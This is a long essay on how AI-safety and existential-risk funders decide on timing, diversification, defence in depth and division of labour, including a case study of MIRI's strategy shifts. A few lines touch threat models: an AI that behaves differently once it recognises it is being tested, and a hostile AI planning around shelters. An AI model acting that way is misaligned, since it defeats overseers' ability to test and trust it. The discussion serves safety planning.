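The figure of three comes from a loose reading of an internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and Multiplier says it could be totally wrong. But the job is better than the degree as long as early work counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work. The quality of the training matters just as much, because if the degree doubled her effectiveness, the two options would be equally good at a figure of three.

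### Researchers and donors

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, challenges the claim that work matters most if AI comes soon. Longer timelines give people more years to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if humanity would go on to use its freedom well.

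Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good the future would be, provided that AI does not take over, if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both ranked 2035 highest, one at 1.3 times the value of 2027 and the other at 1.5 times. They worried more about a handful of people seizing power in the 2027 case, and expected authoritarian governments to control more of the future in the 2045 case. By these estimates, lowering the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

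They think experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well manage that, and should concentrate on early AI. Donors, however, could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by 2027, because setting up projects and training researchers takes time. Their money may do more good closer to 2035, when it might also pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems. Forethought favours timelines of ten years or more for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

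The numbers behind this are guesses, and the researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The distinction between labour and money is more convincing because it rests on how quickly each can be used. A donor who waits until 2035 still has the money, usually with interest, but a researcher who waits cannot make up the lost years of work.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly a single funder should spend its capital to maximise the chance that advanced AI goes well. The funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers and investment. If the safety problem is hard, the best plan was to spend about 35 per cent of the capital each year during the 2020s with a median arrival date of 2030, and 5 or 6 per cent with a median of 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were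 then spending at most 3 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the model. Another simple model recommended only about 3 per cent a year, even within a few decades of the median date. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that money committed to the cause would grow by about 20 per cent a year at first. They counted FTX's foundation among the important funders, but it collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange the following month. Money already spent on training or research was safe from that kind of loss.

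Holding some money back can still be worthwhile if funders will get a clear warning. In one version of Cook and Corlouer's model, funders recognise that advanced AI is six months away and spend a tenth of their money in that time, which improves the result by 36 per cent compared with no warning. They could do this only if they already had grantmakers to choose projects and researchers to carry them out, and most of those people would have needed years of training before the warning came.

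## Whether to spread effort across approaches

Funders who agree about a risk and how soon it may arrive can still disagree about whether to back one way of reducing it or several. For a small donor, a simple economic argument favours putting everything into one project, even though spreading the money sounds prudent.

### The case for choosing one

In *Giving your all*, the economist Landsburg (1997) argued that donors who care only about the people they help should give to a single charity. Suppose someone gives $100 to CARE, which fights poverty, because she thinks it will do more good there than at the American Cancer Society. Her gift is too small to noticeably reduce world poverty, so she faces almost exactly the same choice with her next $100 and should give it to CARE too.

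Landsburg asks donors who split their gifts between CARE and a cancer charity to imagine that somebody else has just given CARE $100. Hardly anyone would then skip CARE and give to the cancer charity instead, even though the other person's $100 does as much good as the donor's own. A donor who switches to the cancer charity after her own gift to CARE is probably giving for the satisfaction of having supported both.

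Suppose a donor splits a small gift between two charities, giving x dollars to the first and y to the second. If a and b are her best estimates of the good that one more dollar does at each, the gift adds about ax + by units of good. Moving a dollar from the second charity to the first changes the total by a − b, so if a is larger, she should give every dollar to the first. Uncertainty about how much good each charity does makes no difference, because her estimates already reflect it.

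The argument for giving to only one charity holds only if the gift is too small to change how much good an additional dollar does at either charity. A $20,000 grant that covers a project's whole budget is too large, because further dollars would do much less there. *The one charity theorem* extends the reasoning to donated time, and to whole classes of charity where single charities are too small to meet the condition.

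Investors spread their money for a reason that doesn't apply to reducing existential risk. Losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help, so they accept a lower average return for a smaller chance of ruin. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays, recommended a varied set of research projects by analogy with finance. An AI safety researcher replied that the analogy was mistaken, because people trying to prevent a catastrophe want to lower its probability and have no separate reason to reduce variance.

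Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent. One project would certainly lower it to 19 per cent. Another has an even chance of lowering it to 17 per cent and an even chance of doing nothing, which makes the overall risk 18.5 per cent. The second project is better, because the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, and it makes extinction less likely. A donor who chose the first would accept a higher chance of extinction to be surer of having helped.

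A small donor may have practical reasons to make more than one gift. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* mentions that supporting several charities can make it easier to get information about them, and that donors may lose heart if the only charity they supported turns out to have achieved nothing. A few token gifts would provide most of both benefits. The entry also notes that new evidence may change a donor's mind, but the donor can then choose differently next year without splitting this year's money.

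### Two approaches that could be wrong

A large funder, or a whole community, spends enough to change how much the next dollar achieves. Suppose there are two approaches to making AI safe, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, meaning that its basic assumptions are correct. An unsound approach always fails, while a sound one succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−s), where s is the amount spent on it. The community has 4 units to spend and needs only one approach to succeed.

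Putting all 4 units into one approach gives it a 98 per cent chance of success if it is sound, and a 49 per cent chance overall. With 2 units each, each approach has an 86 per cent chance of success if it is sound, and a 43 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds then depends on whether the two approaches tend to be sound together.

| | All 4 units on one approach | 2 units on each |
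|---|---|---|
| Soundness is independent | 49% | 68% |
| Both are sound or neither is | 49% | 49% |
| Exactly one is sound | 49% | 86% |

In the first row, both approaches fail with probability 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32 per cent, which leaves a 68 per cent chance of success. In the second row, splitting gains nothing, because when both approaches are sound, the chance that both fail is exp(−2) × exp(−2) = exp(−4), the same as for one approach with all the money.

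The gain from splitting therefore comes from the approaches having separate chances of being unsound, and doesn't depend on risk aversion. Raising spending on one approach from 2 units to 4 adds only 12 percentage points to its chance of success if it is sound, and nothing if it is unsound. The extra 2 units could instead fund a second approach, which might work even if the first is unsound.

The second approach can be worth funding even if it looks much less promising than the first. If the first has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and whether one is sound is independent of whether the other is, the second deserves some of the 4 units as long as its chance is above about 2 per cent. With a budget of only 1 unit, that threshold rises to 27 per cent, because more money for the first approach would still do a lot of good if it is sound.

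This is consistent with Landsburg. Suppose other people have already spent 3 units on the first approach and 1 on the second, and each approach independently has an even chance of being sound. An extra dollar raises the chance of success almost six times as much in the second approach as in the first, so a small donor should give everything to the second. If she instead copied the community's ideal even split, she would waste much of her money. The community's portfolio becomes more varied because individual donors concentrate on the approaches it has underfunded.

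Workers can concentrate in the same way. The researcher who criticised the finance analogy was far more productive in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, than in anything else he had tried. A field can cover ten approaches even if each person in it works on only one.

He also noted that returns may increase at first, since research is very hard for someone working alone in a new subfield, and that alignment methods may do nothing until they are fully mature. If each approach in the example needed at least 3 units to have any effect, an even split would guarantee failure, while concentrating would keep the 49 per cent chance. A funder who gives twenty research directions one person each has a serious problem if returns work this way.

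### Barriers in a row

Some approaches protect people at different stages of the same disaster. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does. A risk causes extinction only by getting past all three, so its probability is

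p = c × g × e.

The chance of extinction, p, is the product of three factors: c, the chance that prevention fails; g, the chance that response fails once prevention has failed; and e, the chance that resilience fails once both of the others have. If an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outbreak, a 20 per cent chance of then spreading worldwide and a 5 per cent chance of then killing everyone, p is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one factor lowers p to 0.05 per cent.

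Funders should therefore compare proportional changes in probability. Cutting the chance of an outbreak from 10 to 5 per cent halves the risk of extinction, while an equal cut of 5 percentage points in the chance of worldwide spread, from 20 to 15 per cent, lowers it by only a quarter. Funders should spend the next dollar wherever a given proportional cut costs least.

Suppose halving the chance that a layer fails initially costs $10 million for resilience, $20 million for response and $30 million for prevention, and each further halving of the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with $10 million should spend it all on resilience. With $80 million, the best plan is to halve resilience failures twice and the other two once each, which cuts the risk to a sixteenth of its original level. Spending only on resilience would buy three halvings, with $10 million left over.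 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly conclude that funding all three layers is usually best only when the total budget is fairly large. If every halving of resilience failures cost $10 million, all the money should go to resilience.

The formula also shows when a layer is a poor investment. Once a large asteroid hits the Earth, its effects are global almost immediately, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies for the survivors. An AI system trying to kill everyone could look for shelters and plan around them, so resilience would be much less useful against it than against an asteroid.

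Multiplying the three factors doesn't require the layers to be independent, because g and e are already conditional on the earlier failures. But a funder can easily estimate g and e wrongly. For example, a virus that escapes a laboratory unnoticed because it spreads before anyone has symptoms is also unusually hard to contain, so g is much higher than the rate at which public health services fail to contain ordinary outbreaks.

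One event can also weaken several layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had diverted extra flights to this one, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway. A regional war could similarly damage the cooperation that countries need to prevent a pandemic and to respond to one. Their model leaves out such interactions and doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks.

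Biosecurity funders now use this reasoning. *Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that stopping engineered pathogens at their source is not enough, and calls work on other layers of defense tractable and severely neglected. An attacker needs to find only one laboratory or supplier that prevention has missed, and every later layer helps against attackers who find one.

### Trying approaches to find out

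A funder may also try several approaches to learn which deserves most of the money. In the two-approach example, suppose a pilot study costing 0.5 units can show for certain whether an approach is sound. Running two pilots leaves 3 units. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one approach is sound, and spending 3 units on a sound approach gives it a 95 per cent chance of success. The overall chance is therefore 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from dividing the budget without pilots. If the pilots cost 1 unit each, the overall chance would be only 65 per cent, and the funder would do better without them.

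This is a reason to spread money briefly and then concentrate it. It doesn't apply if the funder keeps supporting the approach that did worse, or if somebody else has already run the trial and published the result.

However, pilots may be unable to show whether an approach would work when it is needed. An AI safety method can work on every system available today and fail on the first one able to recognise that researchers are testing it. Testing a shelter can show that its doors close and its food keeps, but not that its occupants would rebuild a civilisation. In such cases a pilot mostly shows how well a team works, which helps much more in choosing between teams than between approaches.

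Spreading effort can also help funders test their own judgement. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, suggested that a funder backing ten very different causes could reasonably hope for at least one big success, and should suspect a mistake if it had none. This is a weak test, because if each cause had an independent 10 per cent chance of a big success, even a funder with excellent judgement would have none about 35 per cent of the time. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky conceded that ten is a small number of bets and that all of them would depend on the same people's reasoning.

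### Disagreement about values

Karnofsky's main concern was how to choose between causes when people disagree about what matters. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. His example compared a malaria charity, which could save a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns to free hens from cages, which he estimated could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. Someone who values the two years equally should think the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective, while someone who thinks chickens don't matter morally should think they achieve nothing.

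Open Philanthropy's answer was worldview diversification, putting substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. One of Karnofsky's arguments for this relied only on expected value. He guessed that ten times as much money in an area like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the money would do 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any other. Putting all the money into the best one would do 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly would do 5 + 9 = 14.

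This result holds only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best were 20 times as good as each of the others, concentrating would produce 40 units and an even split only 29. Concentration beats the even split whenever the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Many people who prioritise existential risk think the best worldview's advantage is far larger, because of the number of future lives at stake.

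Karnofsky's second argument doesn't require a common scale. He imagined people with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with a fortune should support everyone's most important causes until returns diminished strongly. He estimated that the rich person would achieve about half as much by their own values, while each of the others would gain a great deal by theirs.

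Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains the organisation's current approach, which includes four worldviews that emphasise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and the inclusion of animals. Coefficient Giving now bases this approach mainly on the idea that some values have no common scale, and accepts that it will therefore fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors, and those confident in one worldview, can sensibly focus on a single area.

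In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that fixed budgets waste opportunities that everyone could recognise. Suppose a foundation gives two worldviews equal budgets each year. In the first year, another $1 million would do 10 units of good by the first worldview's standard or 2 by the second's. In the second year, the same sum would do 4 units by the first's standard or 6 by the second's.

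If the foundation moves $1 million to the first worldview in year one and $1 million back in year two, the first worldview gains 10 and loses 4, and the second loses 2 and gains 6. Both gain overall, without anyone having to compare one kind of good with the other. The foundation could allow such trades, but Sempere regards them as a stopgap. The exchange rate might depend on which side's staff negotiated better, so Sempere would rather have funders estimate relative values directly and apply them every year.

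The objection is convincing against rigid budgets but weaker against dividing money at all, since a foundation can hold two sets of values and still make trades between them. Open Philanthropy suggested something similar in 2017, giving up a modest amount of good as judged by one worldview for an unusually large amount as judged by another. Sempere acknowledges that methods for estimating the value of speculative work on the long-term future are very rudimentary, so a trade that looked good by both sets of values could rest on a bad estimate.

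Worldview diversification mostly determines how much a foundation spends on existential risk overall, but people who share that priority can still have different values. One person may care most about preventing extinction, and another about preventing a permanent dictatorship. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system to detect engineered viruses scores 4 by the first person's values and −1 by the second's, because a dictator could misuse it. A programme to limit government surveillance scores −1 by the first person's values and 4 by the second's, and a compromise project scores 1 by both. Dividing the money equally between the first two projects gives each person 1.5, which is more than the compromise gives them. Funding a mixture of projects that some people dislike can therefore be better for everyone than funding a single project that everyone finds acceptable.

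### Aversion to risk

Some philosophers think it is rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is part of a research project that compared several models of this kind with ordinary expected value. Clatterbuck (2024) reported in a talk about the project, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, that the models often gave different results about which existential risk projects to pursue, though their results matched for some actions. The results differ partly because people can be averse to quite different things.

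Suppose a person wants above all to avoid a bad outcome for the world. One model represents her caution by squaring the chance of doing better than the worst case. If survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the future is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 to her. Raising the chance to 81 per cent increases this to 65.6, a gain of 1.6 units compared with 1 unit under ordinary expected value. She therefore has more reason to reduce existential risk than someone who isn't averse to risk.

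She has no additional reason to spread her money among ways of reducing extinction risk, though. In the two-approach example, splitting the budget raises the chance of success from 49 to 68 per cent, and splitting still ranks higher when both numbers are squared. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, she should choose the same portfolio as everyone else.

Her caution can have disturbing results if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a future full of suffering, worth −100, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance of a good future, worth 100. The expected value is 40, but the squared model gives −100 + 0.8² × 100 + 0.6² × 100 = 0, which is no better than certain extinction. With slightly worse odds, she would prefer extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather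 than delaying it?*, asks whether people who care most about the long-term future should accept such conclusions.

A donor might instead be averse to the possibility that her own money achieves nothing. This attitude does favour spreading gifts around, and it usually favours proven health charities over long-shot attempts to prevent extinction. But it can lead her to leave the world worse off. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the world is worth 10 on heads or 0 on tails. One gift adds 1 either way, leaving the world worth 11 or 1. Another subtracts 8 on heads and adds 12 on tails, leaving it worth 2 or 12. The second gift is plainly better, because an even chance of 12 or 2 is better than an even chance of 11 or 1, but a donor sufficiently worried about her own gift doing harm will choose the first.

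One reader told Rethink Priorities that economists derive risk aversion from the fact that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, rather than treating it as a basic attitude. On that view, a risk-averse funder has to explain why extra good becomes less valuable as it accumulates. This is easy to explain for one person's income but much harder for lives, since the thousandth person a vaccine saves has as much to lose as the first.

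### How independent are today's approaches?

The best reason for a large funder to support several approaches is uncertainty about which ones are sound. This reason is stronger when the approaches are less likely to fail together. Krakovna (2017) argued for variety on the same grounds in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She listed assumptions on which researchers differed, such as how closely future AI would resemble current systems, whether to build AI as one unified system or from many limited parts, and whether to specify goals directly or have the system learn them from people.

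She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work on these grounds, because nobody else was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also mentioned choosing grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check, which would stop reviewers from always picking the approaches they already liked.

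The table above shows the value of coverage. When exactly one of two opposite assumptions is true, splitting the money between them gives an 86 per cent chance of success, which is higher than with independent approaches. If one assumption is more likely, it should get more of the money. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the first dangerous AI will resemble today's systems, and each method works only if the assumption behind it is true. The best plan gives about 3.1 of the 4 units to the likely assumption and 0.9 to the other. That produces a 92 per cent chance of success, compared with 88 per cent if the likely assumption gets everything.

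Since 2017 the assumption that future AI will resemble current systems has become more popular and more plausible, because language models now do much of what people once expected only from distant future systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Krakovna's example of an unusual bet, has shifted its focus to communications. Some of this concentration is a reasonable response to evidence, but the field could still put too little effort into preparing for AI that differs from today's models.

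More recent worries about correlated bets concern funders as well as researchers' assumptions. In a discussion of global health, *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* warns that when one funder with one way of thinking controls most of the money, a single error can spread through the whole system. AI safety faces the same danger. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field building, up from $351 million in 2025. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. The year's total would be more than half of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all AI safety funders, although the two figures may count multi-year grants differently.

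According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff put special effort into helping their best past grantees expand. This is sensible if past performance shows which approaches are sound, but if it mainly shows which teams publish good papers quickly, the policy will direct more money to approaches that suit quick publication. The staff also look for gaps to fill, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. An unusual project therefore has to convince fewer people than before, but it still needs support from someone on the staff.

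But sharing a funder doesn't make two projects fail together. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and also supported Resolution's alignment research. These are partly independent bets, because control may still limit the damage if alignment fails. They are also successive safeguards, since control matters most when alignment has failed.

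But both depend on AI companies using the results. A company in a hurry might skip an expensive alignment method and switch off controls that slow its product down. Thieves who stole a model could run it without either. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a company in a hurry, all three fail together about 5 per cent of the time, and a fourth technical safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce that.

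Policy work can address some of these shared causes by requiring companies to use safeguards or protect their models from theft. It therefore adds more to a mostly technical portfolio than one would expect from its chance of success alone. But policy and technical work can both fail because the first dangerous system arrives too early, before a new law takes effect or researchers finish a new method. Stockpiled food and protective equipment depend much less on how AI companies behave, though they are more useful against pandemics than against a hostile AI.

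Today's approaches probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. In the two-approach example, suppose that if one approach is sound, the other has an 80 per cent chance of being sound too. Splitting the budget would then give a 57 per cent chance of success, compared with 68 per cent if the approaches were independent and 49 per cent if the funder concentrated on one. To judge how close its portfolio is to either extreme, a funder could take its largest grants in pairs and ask what single discovery or event would make both useless, rather than count organisations or research topics, which won't show this.

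## How organisations and funders divide the work

Organisations and funders that try to reduce existential risk choose their own work, partly by guessing what the others will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made two major changes of direction since 2012 and published its reasons both times, so we can check how good its guesses were.

### MIRI gives up outreach

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first four years it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort from 2006 to early 2013 went into outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, and published the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

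MIRI then handed most of this work to other organisations. Its courses in rational thinking became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University took over the Summit. MIRI did less outreach because it was unsure that more would do much good, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were starting to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match (MIRI, 2013).

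MIRI chose to concentrate on "Friendly AI" (AI that keeps humane values as it improves itself), particularly its mathematics. One problem was how an AI could trust a successor that reasons the same way, since Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

It had considered other kinds of research. Papers explaining the basic arguments seemed less urgent because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was forthcoming. Strategy research was valuable, but very few people could do it well, and newcomers couldn't easily catch up because much of the existing analysis hadn't been written up clearly. Mathematics could interest academics who had never worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, commented on one draft within hours.

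MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side. His record alone shows only an absolute advantage, but the claim makes sense because MIRI gave up little by leaving outreach to more prestigious institutes. This is a reason for MIRI to do the mathematics if somebody has to, but whether anyone should do it depends on how much the results are worth. MIRI had far less evidence about their worth than about its comparative advantage.

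MIRI started with workshops that it expected to cost about $5,000 each. Five workshops in 2013 brought in 35 researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, thought the year had produced about as much public Friendly AI research as the previous thirteen years combined, and he expected to hire two of the participants. But only three of the 35 were assistant professors or above, and the workshops led to less independent research than he had hoped. Mathematics had attracted some able young people but not yet many established academics, and top researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough.

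### The doubts of 2013

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed this strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asks whether MIRI should try to build its own Friendly AI or publish work for others to use, whether its technical problems would matter in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people.

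Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI had to. He had little hope of handing safety results to a project that had not been careful from the start. Muehlhauser had more varied reasons. He expected some strategic questions to become clear only when people tried to design a safe system, and he hoped that brilliant mathematicians would go on to think about strategy.

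Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also saw a trade-off between research and outreach. Adding safety to AI systems later would take a lot of technical work. Building it in from the start would take less, but somebody would have to persuade developers to do it. Yudkowsky wanted safety built in from the start, so Steinhardt thought MIRI was giving up outreach while relying on an approach that required more of it.

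The agreed summary, MIRI (2014), records several other disagreements. Steinhardt thought that MIRI's logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, but that statistical methods could be very robust. Karnofsky expected many of the hardest problems to be easier later, with better tools, but Yudkowsky feared that progress would be too fast by then. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

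That last disagreement affects how much difference MIRI could make, because a small institute's early research would matter less if many capable people were going to work on AI safety anyway. More than a thousand people now work on it, which favours Karnofsky and Amodei's view, although Yudkowsky would dispute how useful most of that work is. Steinhardt also looks right about the route to powerful AI, since today's systems learn statistically from data.

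### Was the choice sound at the time?

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew in 2013, when alignment might still have turned out to be easy. He uses that standard to try to avoid judging MIRI unfairly by what people learned later.

Dai writes that a small team could not have found every hidden flaw in its design, so it would have been either too cautious to switch the AI on or reckless if it did. The design would have relied on Yudkowsky's controversial views about the nature of morality. Success would have given a few people enormous power, and most of the world would not have trusted them with it. Dai also thinks the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

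Commenters disagreed about whether this was the plan. One who had spent years around MIRI remembered its aims as making technical progress, creating a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Others cited older statements in which Yudkowsky clearly expected MIRI, or a group like it, to build the AI. In the 2013 transcript he says the work could happen outside "MIRI's basement", as long as the project took safety seriously enough. Building the AI itself was apparently still an option for MIRI, but its research did not depend on doing so.

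Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that any other group building such an AI would face most of the same problems, so Dai had to show that some alternative was better. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for example through embryo selection. Byrnes expected that extra geniuses would speed up dangerous research as much as safety research. He also doubted that MIRI's attempt to build AI had inspired its rivals. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions might have done so, but MIRI could have done that publicity without any plan to build AI. If Byrnes is right, Dai's point about the race was a reason for MIRI to cut back on outreach, which it did.

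Dai's objections to a small team switching on a superintelligence are strong, but they are much weaker when applied to publishing mathematics. MIRI's 2013 choice seems reasonable as an inexpensive trial, especially since hardly anyone else was exploring that approach. The case for staying with it for years was weaker, because MIRI already knew that able critics doubted the mathematics would apply to real AI systems.

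### From mathematics to a campaign

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that relied more on engineering and kept most of its results private. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought the programme had largely failed. In 2023 they decided that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, and were surprised by how seriously the public and officials took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI (2024) set a new objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

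One member of staff disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. An outside supporter wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do policy work. These were good objections, but MIRI had more experience of outreach than they suggest. Its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025), describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, which leaves out the years when it mostly did outreach.

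Demand for public explanation was also much higher than in 2013. MIRI had left much of this work to the Oxford institute, which closed in 2024. MIRI still lacked a university's prestige, but it could call for a worldwide halt without embarrassing a host institution.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. A second team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI also hired people with more suitable backgrounds, including a former director at the White House National Security Council (Stewart, 2025, *MIRI Newsletter 124*). Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but politicians have little reason to tell an author otherwise. MIRI accepts that it is too early to judge the book's effect.

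Changing roles made MIRI's funding less certain. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and did not know how many past funders would support the new work. It asked for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant, a little over half its target. One reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations that had also changed course. Larger gifts followed, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a new anonymous cryptocurrency investor among those who have given at least $500,000.

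MIRI once left outreach to others but now works mainly on persuading the public and governments. Its *Announcing* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 its writers were publishing daily AI news and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading AI conference. In Exame's interview *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares proposed that the United States and China track advanced AI chips as they would nuclear weapons material.

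### Who gets the credit?

Organisations can also divide the work badly because they misjudge their own contributions. Suppose a project worth 100 units of good needs an institute to run it and a grant from either of two foundations, Ash and Birch. If Ash refuses, Birch will pay, so Ash's counterfactual contribution is 0. Birch's is 0 for the same reason. The institute's is 100, because nobody else can run the project. But if both foundations refuse because their counterfactual contributions are 0, the project gets no money.

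Counterfactual contributions can also add up to more than a project's total value. If Ash were the only possible funder of a project worth 100, Ash and the institute could both truthfully report that it would not have happened without them. Each would therefore have a counterfactual contribution of 100, for a total of 200.

Shapley values divide the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. The calculation treats the three participants as joining in a random order and assigns all 100 units to the one whose arrival makes the project possible.

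| Order of joining | Who makes the project possible |
|---|---|
| Institute, Ash, Birch | Ash |
| Institute, Birch, Ash | Birch |
| Ash, institute, Birch | Institute |
| Birch, institute, Ash | Institute |
| Ash, Birch, institute | Institute |
| Birch, Ash, institute | Institute |

The institute makes the project possible in four of the six orders, so it gets about 67 units of credit. Each foundation does so in one order, so it gets about 17.

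Now suppose each foundation could use its money to do 30 units of good elsewhere. The best plan is for one to fund the project and the other to spend its money elsewhere, for a total of 130. If both fund the project, the second grant adds nothing and the total is 100. If neither funds it, the total is 60.

Ash expects to add 100 × (1 − p) units by funding the project, where p is the chance that Birch will fund it. This is more than the 30 units from Ash's alternative only if p is below 70 per cent. If each foundation is 80 per cent sure that the other will fund the project, neither will, even though it is worth more than three times as much as either's alternative. If they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is for each to fund it with a probability of 70 per cent, which gives an expected total of 109 units. If they could talk, they could agree that only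 one of them would fund it, which would raise the total by 21 units to 130.

Shapley values do not solve this problem. If each foundation compared its 17 units of credit with the 30 it could achieve elsewhere, both would refuse to fund the project. Shapley values can also lead a foundation to pay too readily. If Birch has already paid, Ash's Shapley value is still 17, so Ash would choose the project over an alternative worth 10, even though its grant would now add nothing. A funder still needs to estimate what its choice would change, given what others are likely to do.

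The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. With nine possible funders instead of two, the institute's share rises to 90 and each funder's falls to about 1.1, even if the seven extra funders never considered giving. The calculation also requires a value for every possible combination of participants, including many that nobody has tried.

Shapley values are more useful after a joint project, when donors want the organisations' claims of impact to add up to the total. For example, Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford but drew on ideas from MIRI. If the book needed both institutions, each could claim the book's entire impact under the counterfactual method.

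### Coordinating without prices

In his talk on how the effective altruism community can work together, Todd said that people choosing jobs make a similar mistake. They assume that if they turn a job down, someone almost as good will fill it, so they would add little by taking it. He apologised because 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, had helped spread this idea.

When someone turns down a job, often nobody else takes it. Some employers had donors ready to pay for anyone above a certain standard, so one good applicant did not displace another. If somebody else does take the job, they may leave important work behind. Todd had seen people turn down jobs because they thought they were replaceable, and the employer then took someone from a similarly important role.

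Donations work the same way. If Ash funds the project, Birch can spend its money elsewhere and do 30 units of good. Ash has therefore added 30 units, not 0, as long as Birch finds out in time and has somewhere good to spend the money.

Applicants can ask a hiring manager how they compare with the other candidates, and surveys can collect similar information from many employers. 80,000 Hours asked 12 organisations how large a yearly donation they would value as much as a person's work, and the amounts were more than most people could give. Most of the organisations also said they were shorter of talent than of money, though animal charities tended to say the opposite.

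These answers partly substitute for prices, but an employer can exaggerate in a survey without having to pay for it. Todd thought the figures might be too high for this kind of reason. They also go out of date. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field. By then donors had less money than before and many more AI safety projects to choose from, and the main staff shortage seemed to be of mentors and managers. Two years later, funding for AI safety had risen sharply.

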